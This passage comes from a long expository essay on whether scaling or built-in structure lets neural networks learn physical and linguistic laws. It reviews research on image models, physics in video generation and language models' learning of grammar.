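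It also leaves open whether the network would learn the rule or just a wider range of cases. Sun and colleagues used a single cut-off, 988 hectopascals. With enough simulated storms, they could raise the strength allowed in training in steps and test each network on storms slightly stronger than those it had seen. If the networks were learning the law, their errors should shrink with each step. If they were only learning more cases, their predictions would keep levelling off near the strongest storms in their training data.

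## Images and video

Supporters of scaling cite image recognition more often than any other field. Its best networks used to have two facts about images built in. In 2020, a general-purpose transformer with little of that structure overtook them once it was trained on enough images.

### Convolution against attention

A convolutional network, or ConvNet, slides small filters across an image. At each position, a three-by-three filter, for example, multiplies the nine pixels under it by nine weights and adds the results. This design builds in locality, the assumption that a pixel's neighbours matter most, and shift symmetry, the assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response moves with it. A layer that linked every pixel of a 224-by-224 grey image to every output of the same size would need about 2.5 billion weights,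 while the filter needs nine. *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) notes that this design makes ConvNets poorly suited to relating distant parts of an image.

A vision transformer cuts the same image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them as a language model treats words. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. The model adds a list of learned numbers to each patch to mark its position, but these start out random, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Some structure is still built in, because each patch keeps nearby pixels together and every patch goes through the same calculation.

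Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, who introduced this design, compared it with ConvNets after pretraining on different numbers of images. With 1.3 million images the transformers did worse, and with 14 million the gap had largely closed. With 303 million, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A large ConvNet pretrained on the same images reached 87.54% and used about four times the training compute.

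ConvNets then caught up. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the older design and matched leading transformers on several tests. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained ConvNets on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. Error fell as a power of compute, as it does for transformers, and the two did equally well on ImageNet at comparable compute. The best ConvNet reached 90.4% accuracy. Much of the transformer's early lead probably came from being compared with older ConvNets. Building in convolution seems to help a lot with a million images and very little with billions. It doesn't produce the steeper scaling curve that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found for some equivariant networks on molecules.

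Trained transformers also acquire much of the symmetry built into ConvNets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a trained transformer had learned the layout of the image grid, since its position embeddings were similar for neighbouring patches. In 2022 Gruver, Finzi and colleagues measured how far hundreds of pretrained networks departed from exact shift symmetry. Larger and more accurate networks departed less, whatever their architecture, and some transformers were closer to exact symmetry than ConvNets. ConvNets depart from it slightly because some of their operations create detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent.

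This is a success for scale, but an easy one. Shifts, like rotations of a molecule, have a limited range that the training data can cover, and developers usually help by cropping training images at random. There is also no known short law that separates cats from dogs. Video is a harder test because motion follows short laws, and an object can always move faster than any in the training data.

### Balls on a plain background

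Most video generators are diffusion models, like the module that places the atoms in AlphaFold 3. An autoencoder, a separate network, compresses each video into a smaller array of numbers, and a transformer learns to remove random noise added to the array. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and, usually, one or more opening frames.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used such models for the most carefully controlled test of whether scaling lets a model learn physical laws from video. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. They trained models with 22.5 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each kind. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine each ball's speed, and generated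 the other 29. A program then located each ball by its coloured pixels and calculated its speed. This measurement has an average error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos.

Scaling worked almost perfectly at speeds within the training range. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most, close to the limit of the measurement. But the same large model missed one of the simplest laws in physics, that the ball keeps its speed, when the ball's speed or size lay outside the training range. Its error there was 0.427, about 36 times higher. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos. Kang and colleagues also tried a model with 456 million parameters on this task, but it did no better.

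Several features of the design rule out easier explanations. The transformers trained from scratch on these videos alone, so their training data is fully known. They also received no text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a commercial generator may show an apple falling only because the prompt said it would. Kang and colleagues also checked that the autoencoder could reproduce the events accurately. Most importantly, the larger datasets covered the same range of speeds more densely, which separates the effect of more data from the effect of wider coverage.

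The model's errors often resembled its training examples. When it was trained on balls with speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, then shown opening frames with a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges. As the researchers narrowed the gap, the model interpolated correctly. In another experiment, they trained only on fast balls but included mirror-image copies, so that some balls moved left. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it turn round, apparently because a fast ball moving left was the closest match in its training data.

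They then tested which properties determine the "closest" training example for such a model. One training set contained only red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a square as soon as it began generating frames, without exception in 1,400 tests of this kind. Another set contained small red balls and large blue ones. Given a small blue ball or a large red one, the model changed its size and kept its colour in all 202 tests. Tests of each pair of properties gave an order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. This order is badly wrong for the law of inertia, because colour has no effect on motion and velocity is the one quantity that the law requires to stay the same.

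Scaling worked much better on new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulated world, each video showed four objects of different types, out of eight, falling and colliding, which gives 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues held back ten for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos looked physically wrong. With 6 combinations in the training data, 67% of the test videos looked wrong. That fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, it was 24%. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so variety and volume grew together, but the researchers think variety is what matters.

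These models were tiny compared with some current generators, which have around 30 billion parameters, and internet video includes a far wider range of speeds. Training on that range would turn many cases of extrapolation into interpolation, which the models handle well. But as with simulated storms, good results would not show whether the models had found the law or only learned a wider range of cases. Following the short rule at unseen speeds takes an inductive bias, and in this experiment neither model size nor data produced one.

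Built-in structure can supply such a bias. *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics* (2016) describes a network that treats a scene as separate objects and predicts how they affect one another. The network was trained on scenes of three to five balls and also worked on scenes of six to eight, with velocity errors about 3 to 10 times smaller than those of less structured networks. This was an easier problem than Kang's, because the network received positions and velocities instead of pixels, and the test added balls rather than making them faster.

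### How current video generators score

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the most widely used test on real footage. It consists of 66 experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, each filmed twice from three angles. A model sees the start of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score combines how closely the generated video matches the real one in the location, timing and amount of movement, and in its pixels. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

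Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the original test in *Physics-IQ Verified*, when its highest score was 62.6. They found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos and movements unrelated to the experiment in 59. After they corrected both problems and revised the scoring formula, six current generators scored between 25 and 35. The scores also depended heavily on things other than physics. Clearer prompts raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 on the original test from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera stopped moving. The same product had scored 42.8 with the old prompts six months earlier.

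On the corrected test, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports a score of 45.5, ahead of 42.7 for the next model. Its transformer has about 30 billion parameters, but its developers attribute the gain largely to training clips chosen for visible physical events and captions that describe each contact and movement in order. This adds structure through the data, whereas *MotionCore* (2026) adds it through the architecture, by attaching a neural simulator of rigid objects to a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. With the simulator attached, the small model's score on part of the corrected test rose from 20.1 to 30.3, level with ordinary generators of 5 and 8 billion parameters. A generator with 33 billion still scored higher, at 39.4. These models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison of structure and size.

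Because Physics-IQ compares a video with one particular film, a low score doesn't show which law the model broke. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured the laws directly. Each of their 40 tasks has a relationship that can be checked without knowing the scale of the picture. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. They scored 1,280 videos from eight models. A video can earn 15 points for keeping the required objects and events visible and 85 for the measured physics, which counts as zero if the visibility score is too low. A clear video with entirely wrong physics therefore scores 15. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.76.

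| Task | Lowest of eight models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Water reaches the same level in connected tubes | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| A light beam reflects from a mirror | 0 | 96.2 |
| A longer pendulum swings more slowly, by the right ratio | 16.0 | 67.1 |
| A ball falls from rest | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| Two equal balls collide | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| Floating ice melts | 0 | 95.6 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 0 | 15.0 |

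The models did best where the correct result is a still picture. Water standing level in connected tubes looks the same in every example, so a model can get it right by appearance. A video of a fall must show the right distance at every moment, and a ball dropped from rest should fall four times as far in twice the time. According to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), an announcement in the Chinese technology press, the free-fall videos averaged 98.75 for visible consistency and 13.88 for physics. In its examples, the balls fall at a nearly constant speed.

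The two ice tasks test whether a model can apply the same law, Archimedes' principle, to a new case. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that much water, so the level stays the same. A stone frozen into the ice also pushes aside its weight in water while it floats, but when the ice melts, the stone sinks and pushes aside only its own volume of water, which is less, so the level drops. Seedance scored 95.6 on plain ice. Its videos of the ice with the stone were clear but scored zero for physics, as did those of the other seven models. Four videos per task is thin evidence, but the result is what one would expect of a model that has learned how melting ice usually looks.

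Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 animations drawn to obey the laws, and the animations scored 97.5 on average. People are much less dependable judges. Two people ranking the same pair of generated videos agreed only 57% of the time.

A later test suggests that video models get quantities wrong by making motion too typical. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checked single objects against a law, then compared two objects in the same scene, such as pendulums of different lengths. The models did worse on the comparison in 42 of 48 cases. In about three quarters of the videos from the two strongest models, Seedance and MiniMax-H3, the objects behaved more alike than the law predicts. The median video showed only 33% of the predicted difference for Seedance and 17% for MiniMax-H3. Kang's models similarly shifted unfamiliar speeds towards typical ones. *Apple-π*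 (2026) found that video models also generally do worse when one law has to take over from another, because the speed and position at the end of one stage must carry into the next.

### Physical information inside the network

A model's videos may break laws that its activations still reflect. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open video generators in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. They used clips from two benchmarks. Half of the clips showed impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or defying gravity. To feed an existing clip into a diffusion model, they ran the generating process backwards in 100 small steps, from video to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

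Averaged over both benchmarks, the probes were right 81.27% of the time on the best of the three generators, against 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2, a Meta model whose training is meant to favour this kind of knowledge. Probes on the compressed video before it entered the transformer were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The transformer must therefore have computed the signal itself, although it was trained only to remove noise. The probes could also recover a thrown ball's starting position and speed from Kang's videos, with an R² of at least 0.88.

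The finding weakens any claim that generators learn only surface appearance, but it falls far short of showing that they learn a law. The probes were trained on labelled clips of the same kind as the test clips, so they may respond to the visual oddity of a vanishing object. The model also may not use a quantity just because a probe can read it. Esmati and colleagues did find that adding noise to some layers lowered the probe's plausibility scores for the generated videos, but the most sensitive layers were mostly not the ones where the signal was easiest to read. The smallest of the three generators gave the best result, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Kang's experiments also show that a model can have the ball's speed available and still change it.

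### Predicting pixels or predicting descriptions

OpenAI titled its 2024 report on Sora "Video generation models as world simulators". The hope is that a large enough model trained on enough video will learn physics, because it can't predict the next frames of every video without working out how things move. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits current generators with learning physical principles simply from watching videos. Its example is a clip from Google's Veo 3 in which a basketball bounces down a staircase, obeying gravity and deforming when it lands.

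Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and long Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) summarises LeCun's position as a claim that generating pixels and having a causal model of the world are different things. LeCun's alternative changes what the network has to predict, and the difference shows in the two losses. In the form that *StrucPhysVideo* uses, a diffusion model receives a mixture of the compressed video z and noise ε,

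z(τ) = (1 − τ)z + τε

where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error in its estimate of ε − z. Every part of the picture counts. Suppose a ball ten pixels wide crosses a frame of 128 by 128 pixels in front of moving leaves. Drawing the ball in entirely the wrong place spoils about 160 pixels, or 1% of the frame, while the leaves may fill half of it. Training then spends most of its effort on leaves that nobody could predict exactly.

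V-JEPA (video joint embedding predictive architecture) hides part of a video and predicts a description of the hidden part. An encoder network, E, turns the visible part x into a list of numbers. From these, a predictor network, P, predicts the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder, E′, produces for the hidden part y. The loss is the distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y). The description doesn't have to include unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves, so the encoder can leave them out. But the encoder could also leave out everything, because producing the same numbers for every video can make the loss zero. The main safeguard against this is to hold the copy fixed during each training step of the other networks.

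LeCun's argument is compatible with scaling, though it is sometimes read as opposing it. V-JEPA is also a large network trained on a great deal of video. He wants to use the loss to build in a decision about which information matters, and a loss is as much a form of structure as a convolution is. The diffusion loss also builds in such a decision, because it treats every pixel as equally worth predicting. Neither loss contains a law of motion, so both are weak, general biases that leave the model to learn physics from the data.

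The evidence that the new objective helps is moderate. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, used V-JEPA 2 to steer an existing generator towards more plausible videos, which improved its physics by about 6%. A fuller version of the method, in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), produced the record of 62.6 on the original Physics-IQ without further training. But the same paper reports that V-JEPA 2 represents weight and friction only to a limited extent, and attributes this to narrow training data. An encoder that is free to drop detail might also drop a quantity that a law needs. Esmati and colleagues used probes and found at least as much physical information in networks trained to remove noise.

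Kang's experiments with moving balls pose a problem for both sides. The balls moved on a plain background, with no irrelevant detail such as leaves to affect the loss, yet the diffusion models still copied the nearest training case at new speeds. Irrelevant detail therefore cannot be the main reason for that failure, and a loss designed to ignore such detail may not fix it.

Another possibility is that watching video is not enough, whatever the training loss. The published version of the Physics-IQ paper, *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), argues that a model that never acts cannot see what an intervention causes, as a child does when playing with toys, and so can hardly separate causes from correlations. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this perhaps the most consequential open question in the field. Some developers already train on actions. For example,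 a second version of *StrucPhysVideo* learns from a robot's commands and video of the results. But the argument is too strong as a general rule, since Kepler found his laws from observations of planets that nobody could intervene on.

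## Language: whether grammar must be built in

Since the 1960s, linguists have debated Noam Chomsky's claim that children could not learn grammar from the speech they hear unless part of it were innate. Language models are relevant to this debate because their designers build in no grammar and can train the same network on as many words as a child hears or on a large part of the internet. Grammar also has short rules that hold across countless sentences, whereas no short rule separates cats from dogs.

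### Too little evidence for the right rule

English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "has", to the front. "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?" When a statement has two auxiliaries, the speaker must choose which one to move. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The boy who has talked can read". Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Has the boy who talked can read?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Can the boy who has talked read?" Linguists call the first rule linear, because it depends only on word order, and the second hierarchical, because it depends on how the clauses are nested. The two rules produce the same result for nearly every question a child hears.

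Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus rests on cases like this. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. The speech a child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and most of the rival rules fit it.
3. Children reliably settle on the right rule anyway.
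4. It is not obvious how a learner with only general abilities could do this.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

There is evidence that children learn the rule. In a 1987 study by Crain and Nakayama, children aged about three to four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children, up to nearly six, did so 80% of the time. There is also evidence that the speech they hear is a poor guide. Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults address to children could tell the two rules apart. But speech to children averages about five words a sentence, so ten million words contain two million sentences, and 0.1% of those would be 2,000 examples, which may or may not be too few, depending on the learner.

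The argument that grammar must be built in is weakest where it concludes that the necessary biases are specific to language. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs some bias, but a preference for nesting one thing inside another could belong to thought in general. Children may also infer the rule indirectly, from other constructions in which clauses behave as units.

### Piantadosi against Chomsky

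Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that language models show a general learner can do it. They produce grammatical text without any of the innate principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary. Piantadosi also rejects the idea that fitting parameters is something less than building a theory. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens as 1/r or as 1/r², and writes

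F = α·(1/r) + (1 − α)·(1/r²)

If the measurements put α close to 0, the physicist has chosen the inverse-square law by fitting a parameter. Piantadosi argues that training a network also chooses a theory by fitting parameters, but from a vastly larger set.

The comparison leaves out much of the difficulty. The physicist has already chosen the right variable, r, and narrowed the options to two laws, one of which fits the data better than the other. The transformer trained on orbits also had to search a huge space of theories, but its data fitted Kepler's solution as well as Newton's.

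Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, argue that prediction is not explanation. One can predict that a dropped apple will fall, but an explanation adds that any such object would fall and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They hold that an innate universal grammar limits the languages people can learn, whereas language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". A theory that permits every language would not explain why human languages have the form they do.

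Chomsky and colleagues also suggested that a model might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Piantadosi reports that models of the time already got such sentences right. Their wrong prediction does not affect their point about impossible languages. Piantadosi's answer to that point is that no network is neutral, since each architecture learns some patterns more easily than others.

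The amount of data is a bigger problem for Piantadosi, who accepts that the models train on at least a few thousand times as many words as a child hears. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, call children's success with so little exposure the central mystery of language learning. Children may hear too little to learn grammar from the evidence alone, even if the internet contains enough. In that case, a model trained on the internet would be weak evidence about how children learn. Some linguists nevertheless accept part of Piantadosi's argument. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, wants Chomsky's tradition to regain its central role but counts the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus among the tradition's real problems.

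### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers can settle part of this question by training a network on less text. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites teams to train the best model they can on a fixed amount of text. Its two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children need fewer than 100 million words to learn a language, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more and still do worse than people on many tests.

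Yedetore and colleagues tested question formation at this scale by training transformers and LSTMs on 9.6 million words that adults had spoken to children. As with the orbits, the networks predicted well without finding the rule. Their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was about 20, against 24 for a strong model based on counts of five-word sequences. The researchers then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", built six candidate questions from each, and checked which one each network gave the highest probability. That question followed the nesting of the clauses only 27% of the time for the transformers and 26% for the LSTMs. Most often it had the form "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front and deletes the main one.

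Yang and colleagues trained models on up to 100 million words and also tested other constructions that linguists regard as hard to learn from speech, including reflexives and islands. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is English, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which a transformer gave the grammatical version a higher probability, compared with 50% for guessing.

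| Training text | Questions | Reflexives | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, child-like mixture | 55.0 | 53.4 | 67.9 |
| 50 million words, child-like mixture | 54.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| 100 million words, child-like mixture | 51.9 | 73.1 | 81.5 |
| 100 million words of Wikipedia | 60.4 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text | 78.7 | 77.5 | 95.1 |

GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored above 90% on every construction, so scale does eventually produce the right behaviour. Within the range that matters for children, though, more words helped with reflexives and islands but not with questions.

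Yang and colleagues treat scores reliably above 50% as evidence that a network can learn without innate syntax, but that threshold is too low for questions. When they removed every sentence that directly supported the right rule from the 10-million-word corpus, the transformer scored 55.7%, while a model that only counts five-word sequences scored 60.7%. The counting model cannot represent one clause inside another, so a score in the fifties does not show that a network has learned the hierarchical rule.

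Removing those direct examples had no consistent effect on the transformers, which suggests that whatever they learned came from other sentences. On reflexives, children reach about 89% by the age of six. The children's tests differed from the networks', so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. The amount of text a child gets is not enough for these networks to learn the question rule. This supports the claim that the data are too poor, but it doesn't show that children make up the difference with an innate grammar.

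The result also doesn't extend to grammar as a whole. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose the hard cases, and Piantadosi cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words reliably encoded most features of syntax. Further training went largely into other skills, such as knowledge of the world.

### Giving the network trees

Linguists draw the nesting of a sentence as a tree, with the main clause at the top and the clauses inside it as branches. An obvious remedy is to build trees into the network. In 2020 McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks on sentences that fitted both the linear and the hierarchical rule. According to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), standard recurrent networks generalised the wrong way, while those given each sentence's tree as input generalised correctly.

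Later work weakened the case for building in trees. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five training objectives for transformers, whose architecture does not favour hierarchical generalisation. Training them to predict the next word helped them generalise hierarchically, whereas most earlier failures came from networks trained to convert one sentence into another. Murty and colleagues found that networks could also learn the hierarchical rule if trained long after they had fitted the data. Yang and colleagues point out that most of these successes used artificial sentences, which are much tidier than speech.

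They also tried three built-in biases on 10 million words of child-like text. One used a parser to steer the transformer's attention towards words that are close in the syntax tree. One trained the network first on strings of nested brackets. One made the network favour recent words early in training, to imitate a small child's limited memory. The tree bias gave the best scores on general tests of grammar. On the constructions in the table, it helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands, which improved when the researchers combined the brackets with the preference for recent words. If the network's main problem were the lack of a tree bias, adding one should have helped with all of these constructions.

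### Languages that people could not learn

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They rewrote the BabyLM text in ways that no human language would allow and trained a small GPT-2 on each version five times. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, at random or by a fixed scheme. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest removed the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural and put a marker four words later, so a speaker would have to count words to place it.

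Ordinary English, or the closest equivalent, always had the lowest perplexity, and the random shuffles had the highest. The reversed languages came much closer to English, and the differences for the counting languages were very small. The network did learn to count, but a finer test showed that it predicted the marker better when the marker came directly after the verb than when it came four words later.

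The strength of this evidence depends on the language tested. Failure to learn randomly shuffled languages is weak evidence of a human-like bias, because they have no word order to learn. Counting rules are a better test. A rule that places a marker four words after the verb is very short, so Solomonoff's ideal learner would learn it almost at once. If people cannot learn such rules, as many linguists hold, then human learners have some bias beyond a general preference for short descriptions. Kallini and colleagues found that language models had only a small handicap on languages with such rules.

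Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the nested units of a sentence. Their control places the marker directly after the verb, a rule that can also be described by counting words, with zero words after the verb instead of four. The gap may therefore reflect only distance, not nesting.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) repeated the experiment in nine languages with six kinds of distortion. GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as chance would give. It learned fully reversed sentences at least as easily as normal ones in seven of the nine languages. Ordinary Russian and Italian were also harder for it than every distorted version of the other seven languages. This last result is weaker evidence than it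 seems, because a language with many word endings has more distinct forms to predict, which alone can raise its perplexity.

The disagreement may come from details of training. Ziv and colleagues split text into words differently and left out the gradual start to training that Kallini and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that such choices could change the results. Counting how many comparisons favor each side also ignores the size of the differences. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports another pattern, with a final loss of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text, but from a single training run of each. If the preference depends on how the networks are trained, it is weak evidence that they share human biases.

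Jeffrey Bowers argues in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the failures on shuffled text are irrelevant, and that a model which easily learns even some impossible languages cannot be an adequate model of human learning. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also questions whether models can tell the two kinds of language apart, but adds that nobody knows which languages are impossible, so Kallini and colleagues' ranking of them is arbitrary. The evidence from people is narrower than the debate suggests, consisting largely of brain studies in which the language areas become less active when someone processes an impossible structure. Without a clear list of the languages people cannot learn, neither side can evaluate the models properly.

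### Combining familiar parts

A person who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this ability, which they called systematicity, is basic to thought and that neural networks would not acquire it reliably. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) measures systematicity by comparing a model's accuracy on the combinations in its training data with its accuracy on new combinations of the same parts.

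In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made such a test, SCAN, which consists of about 21,000 simple commands and the actions that carry them out. "Walk twice", for example, becomes WALK WALK. When they held back commands at random, recurrent networks got more than 99% of them right. But when the training data included "jump" only as a single command, along with many combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice", the best result on new commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", was about 1%. The best result on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training was about 21%.

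Five years later Lake and Baroni fixed much of this by changing the training tasks, without giving the network any built-in rules for combining words. They trained an ordinary transformer on many small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one puzzle, the examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "dax fep" three red circles. The network then has to work out "zup fep". The same words mean something else in the next puzzle, so storing their meanings in the parameters doesn't help. To reduce the loss, the network has to learn to infer the meanings from the examples and apply words like "fep" to words they haven't appeared with.

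On puzzles like these, people gave the right answer about 81% of the time. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. When Lake and Baroni applied the same kind of training to SCAN, the network's error on the "jump" commands dropped below 1%, but it still failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on.

Large language models can also solve SCAN with help. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the longer commands from 16% to over 99%, using a handful of worked examples and prompts that broke each command into shorter ones. The model already had the skill it needed, but the researchers had to supply the strategy of breaking the commands down.

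*Compositional-ARC* (2025) concludes from a survey that language models do not reliably combine parts as people do, and that they tend to do better on combinations that their training data cover well. Models struggled with invented word roots in Turkish and Finnish, and did worse as words took more endings. In one of the surveyed studies, the data needed for chains of several steps grew at least as fast as the square of the number of components, and adding parameters made little difference.

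*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) links performance to how evenly the parts are spread through the training data. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports a benefit from scaling, but its result also depends on training data that cover enough of the possible tasks. Many of these studies used models that have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the failures may have shrunk. But the studies consistently found that variety helps more than size, as Kang and colleagues found for video.

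Changing the training tasks counts as building in structure if the designer chose the tasks to produce a particular generalisation, just as adding rotated copies of a molecule to the training data does. Lake and Baroni wrote the grammars that generated the puzzles, and in every grammar a word keeps its meaning in new combinations. The structure they added is weak, though, because it contains no rule of English, or even of SCAN, and would suit music or arithmetic as well as it suits language.

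Ordinary text may set similar puzzles, since writers often define a new term and then use it. If so, a large model gets some of this training from its ordinary data, and may learn a bias that a designer has to add at small scale. Both routes still have a limit, because the network practiced on short puzzles but failed on longer sequences, and so did not learn a rule that works at any length.

### Use, inner grammar and explanation

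Scaling has largely taught language models to use grammar correctly. GPT-5.4's scores on the hard English constructions leave little doubt about this, and Piantadosi was right that a network could learn to do it without innate principles. Using a rule is still different from being able to state it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that a model trained only on prediction assigns probabilities from which one can read judgements of grammaticality, but seems unable to give those judgements when asked.

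The evidence that networks learn an internal grammar is mixed. Piantadosi cites studies that found patterns resembling linguists' trees in networks' activations, and one in which the more tree-like networks generalised better. Kallini and colleagues copied activations from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, and the network then predicted the plural marker, which shows that it was using what it had encoded about the subject. But their networks trained on counting languages developed the same mechanism, so it is not special to human grammar. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that a transformer with decent scores on new combinations relied partly on features unrelated to syntax.

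Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested how abstract a network's learned grammar is. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", not with the nearer noun. They trained small transformers on a first language, including sentences that reveal this rule for some networks and leaving them out for others. They then trained the networks on English text without such sentences. A network with a general idea of nesting should carry the rule over to English. Seeing the revealing sentences in German raised accuracy in English by 1.7 percentage points, in Russian by 1.0 and in Japanese by 0.5. When the first language was also English, the gain was 5.5 points. But when the researchers gave every English word a new code in the second stage, the transfer failed, even though the grammar was identical. These networks had tied what they learned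 to particular words, whereas a person who had grasped the rule could apply it to a new vocabulary. Much larger multilingual models may do better.

Scale has contributed least to explaining why human languages are as they are. Piantadosi replies that Newton's laws do not explain why they hold instead of others, and this is not considered a flaw in them. But Newton's laws do rule things out, such as a planet that speeds up as it moves away from its star. A trained model similarly rules out bad English sentences, which makes it something like a theory of English. A theory of human language would have to rule out languages, and the untrained network with its learning method rules out very few. More data would probably make this worse, since a learner with enough examples can overcome almost any soft preference.

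Ziv and colleagues and Piantadosi agree that communication and history shape languages as well as learning, and that small biases can grow as each generation learns from the last. Kallini and colleagues propose that people and networks may share a bias toward keeping words that help to predict each other close together. In people, this bias would come from understanding speech as it arrives, and in networks from predicting one word at a time. The proposal is a candidate for a real law, and it is short and can be tested on every language. The linguists who proposed it used networks as experimental subjects, but had to formulate the law themselves. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against taking the language-model research of 2026 as the limit of what such work can teach linguists.

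## Human behaviour and the laws of cognition

Psychologists have long looked for short laws that cover human abilities other than grammar. Hick's law, for example, relates people's response time to their uncertainty about the right response. Going from two equally likely options to four adds about as much time as going from four to eight. If Sutton is right that minds are too complex for simple accounts, rules like this should hold only in narrow settings.

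### Two laws of cognition

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of generalisation. Suppose someone learns that a berry of a certain colour made them ill. The probability that they expect the same of another berry is

g(d) = e^(−kd)

where d is how different the two colours seem and k is a constant. If k is 0.7, the probability halves with each unit of distance, from 100% to 50%, 25% and 12%. Shepard found this curve for colours, sizes and speech sounds, and in pigeons as well as people.

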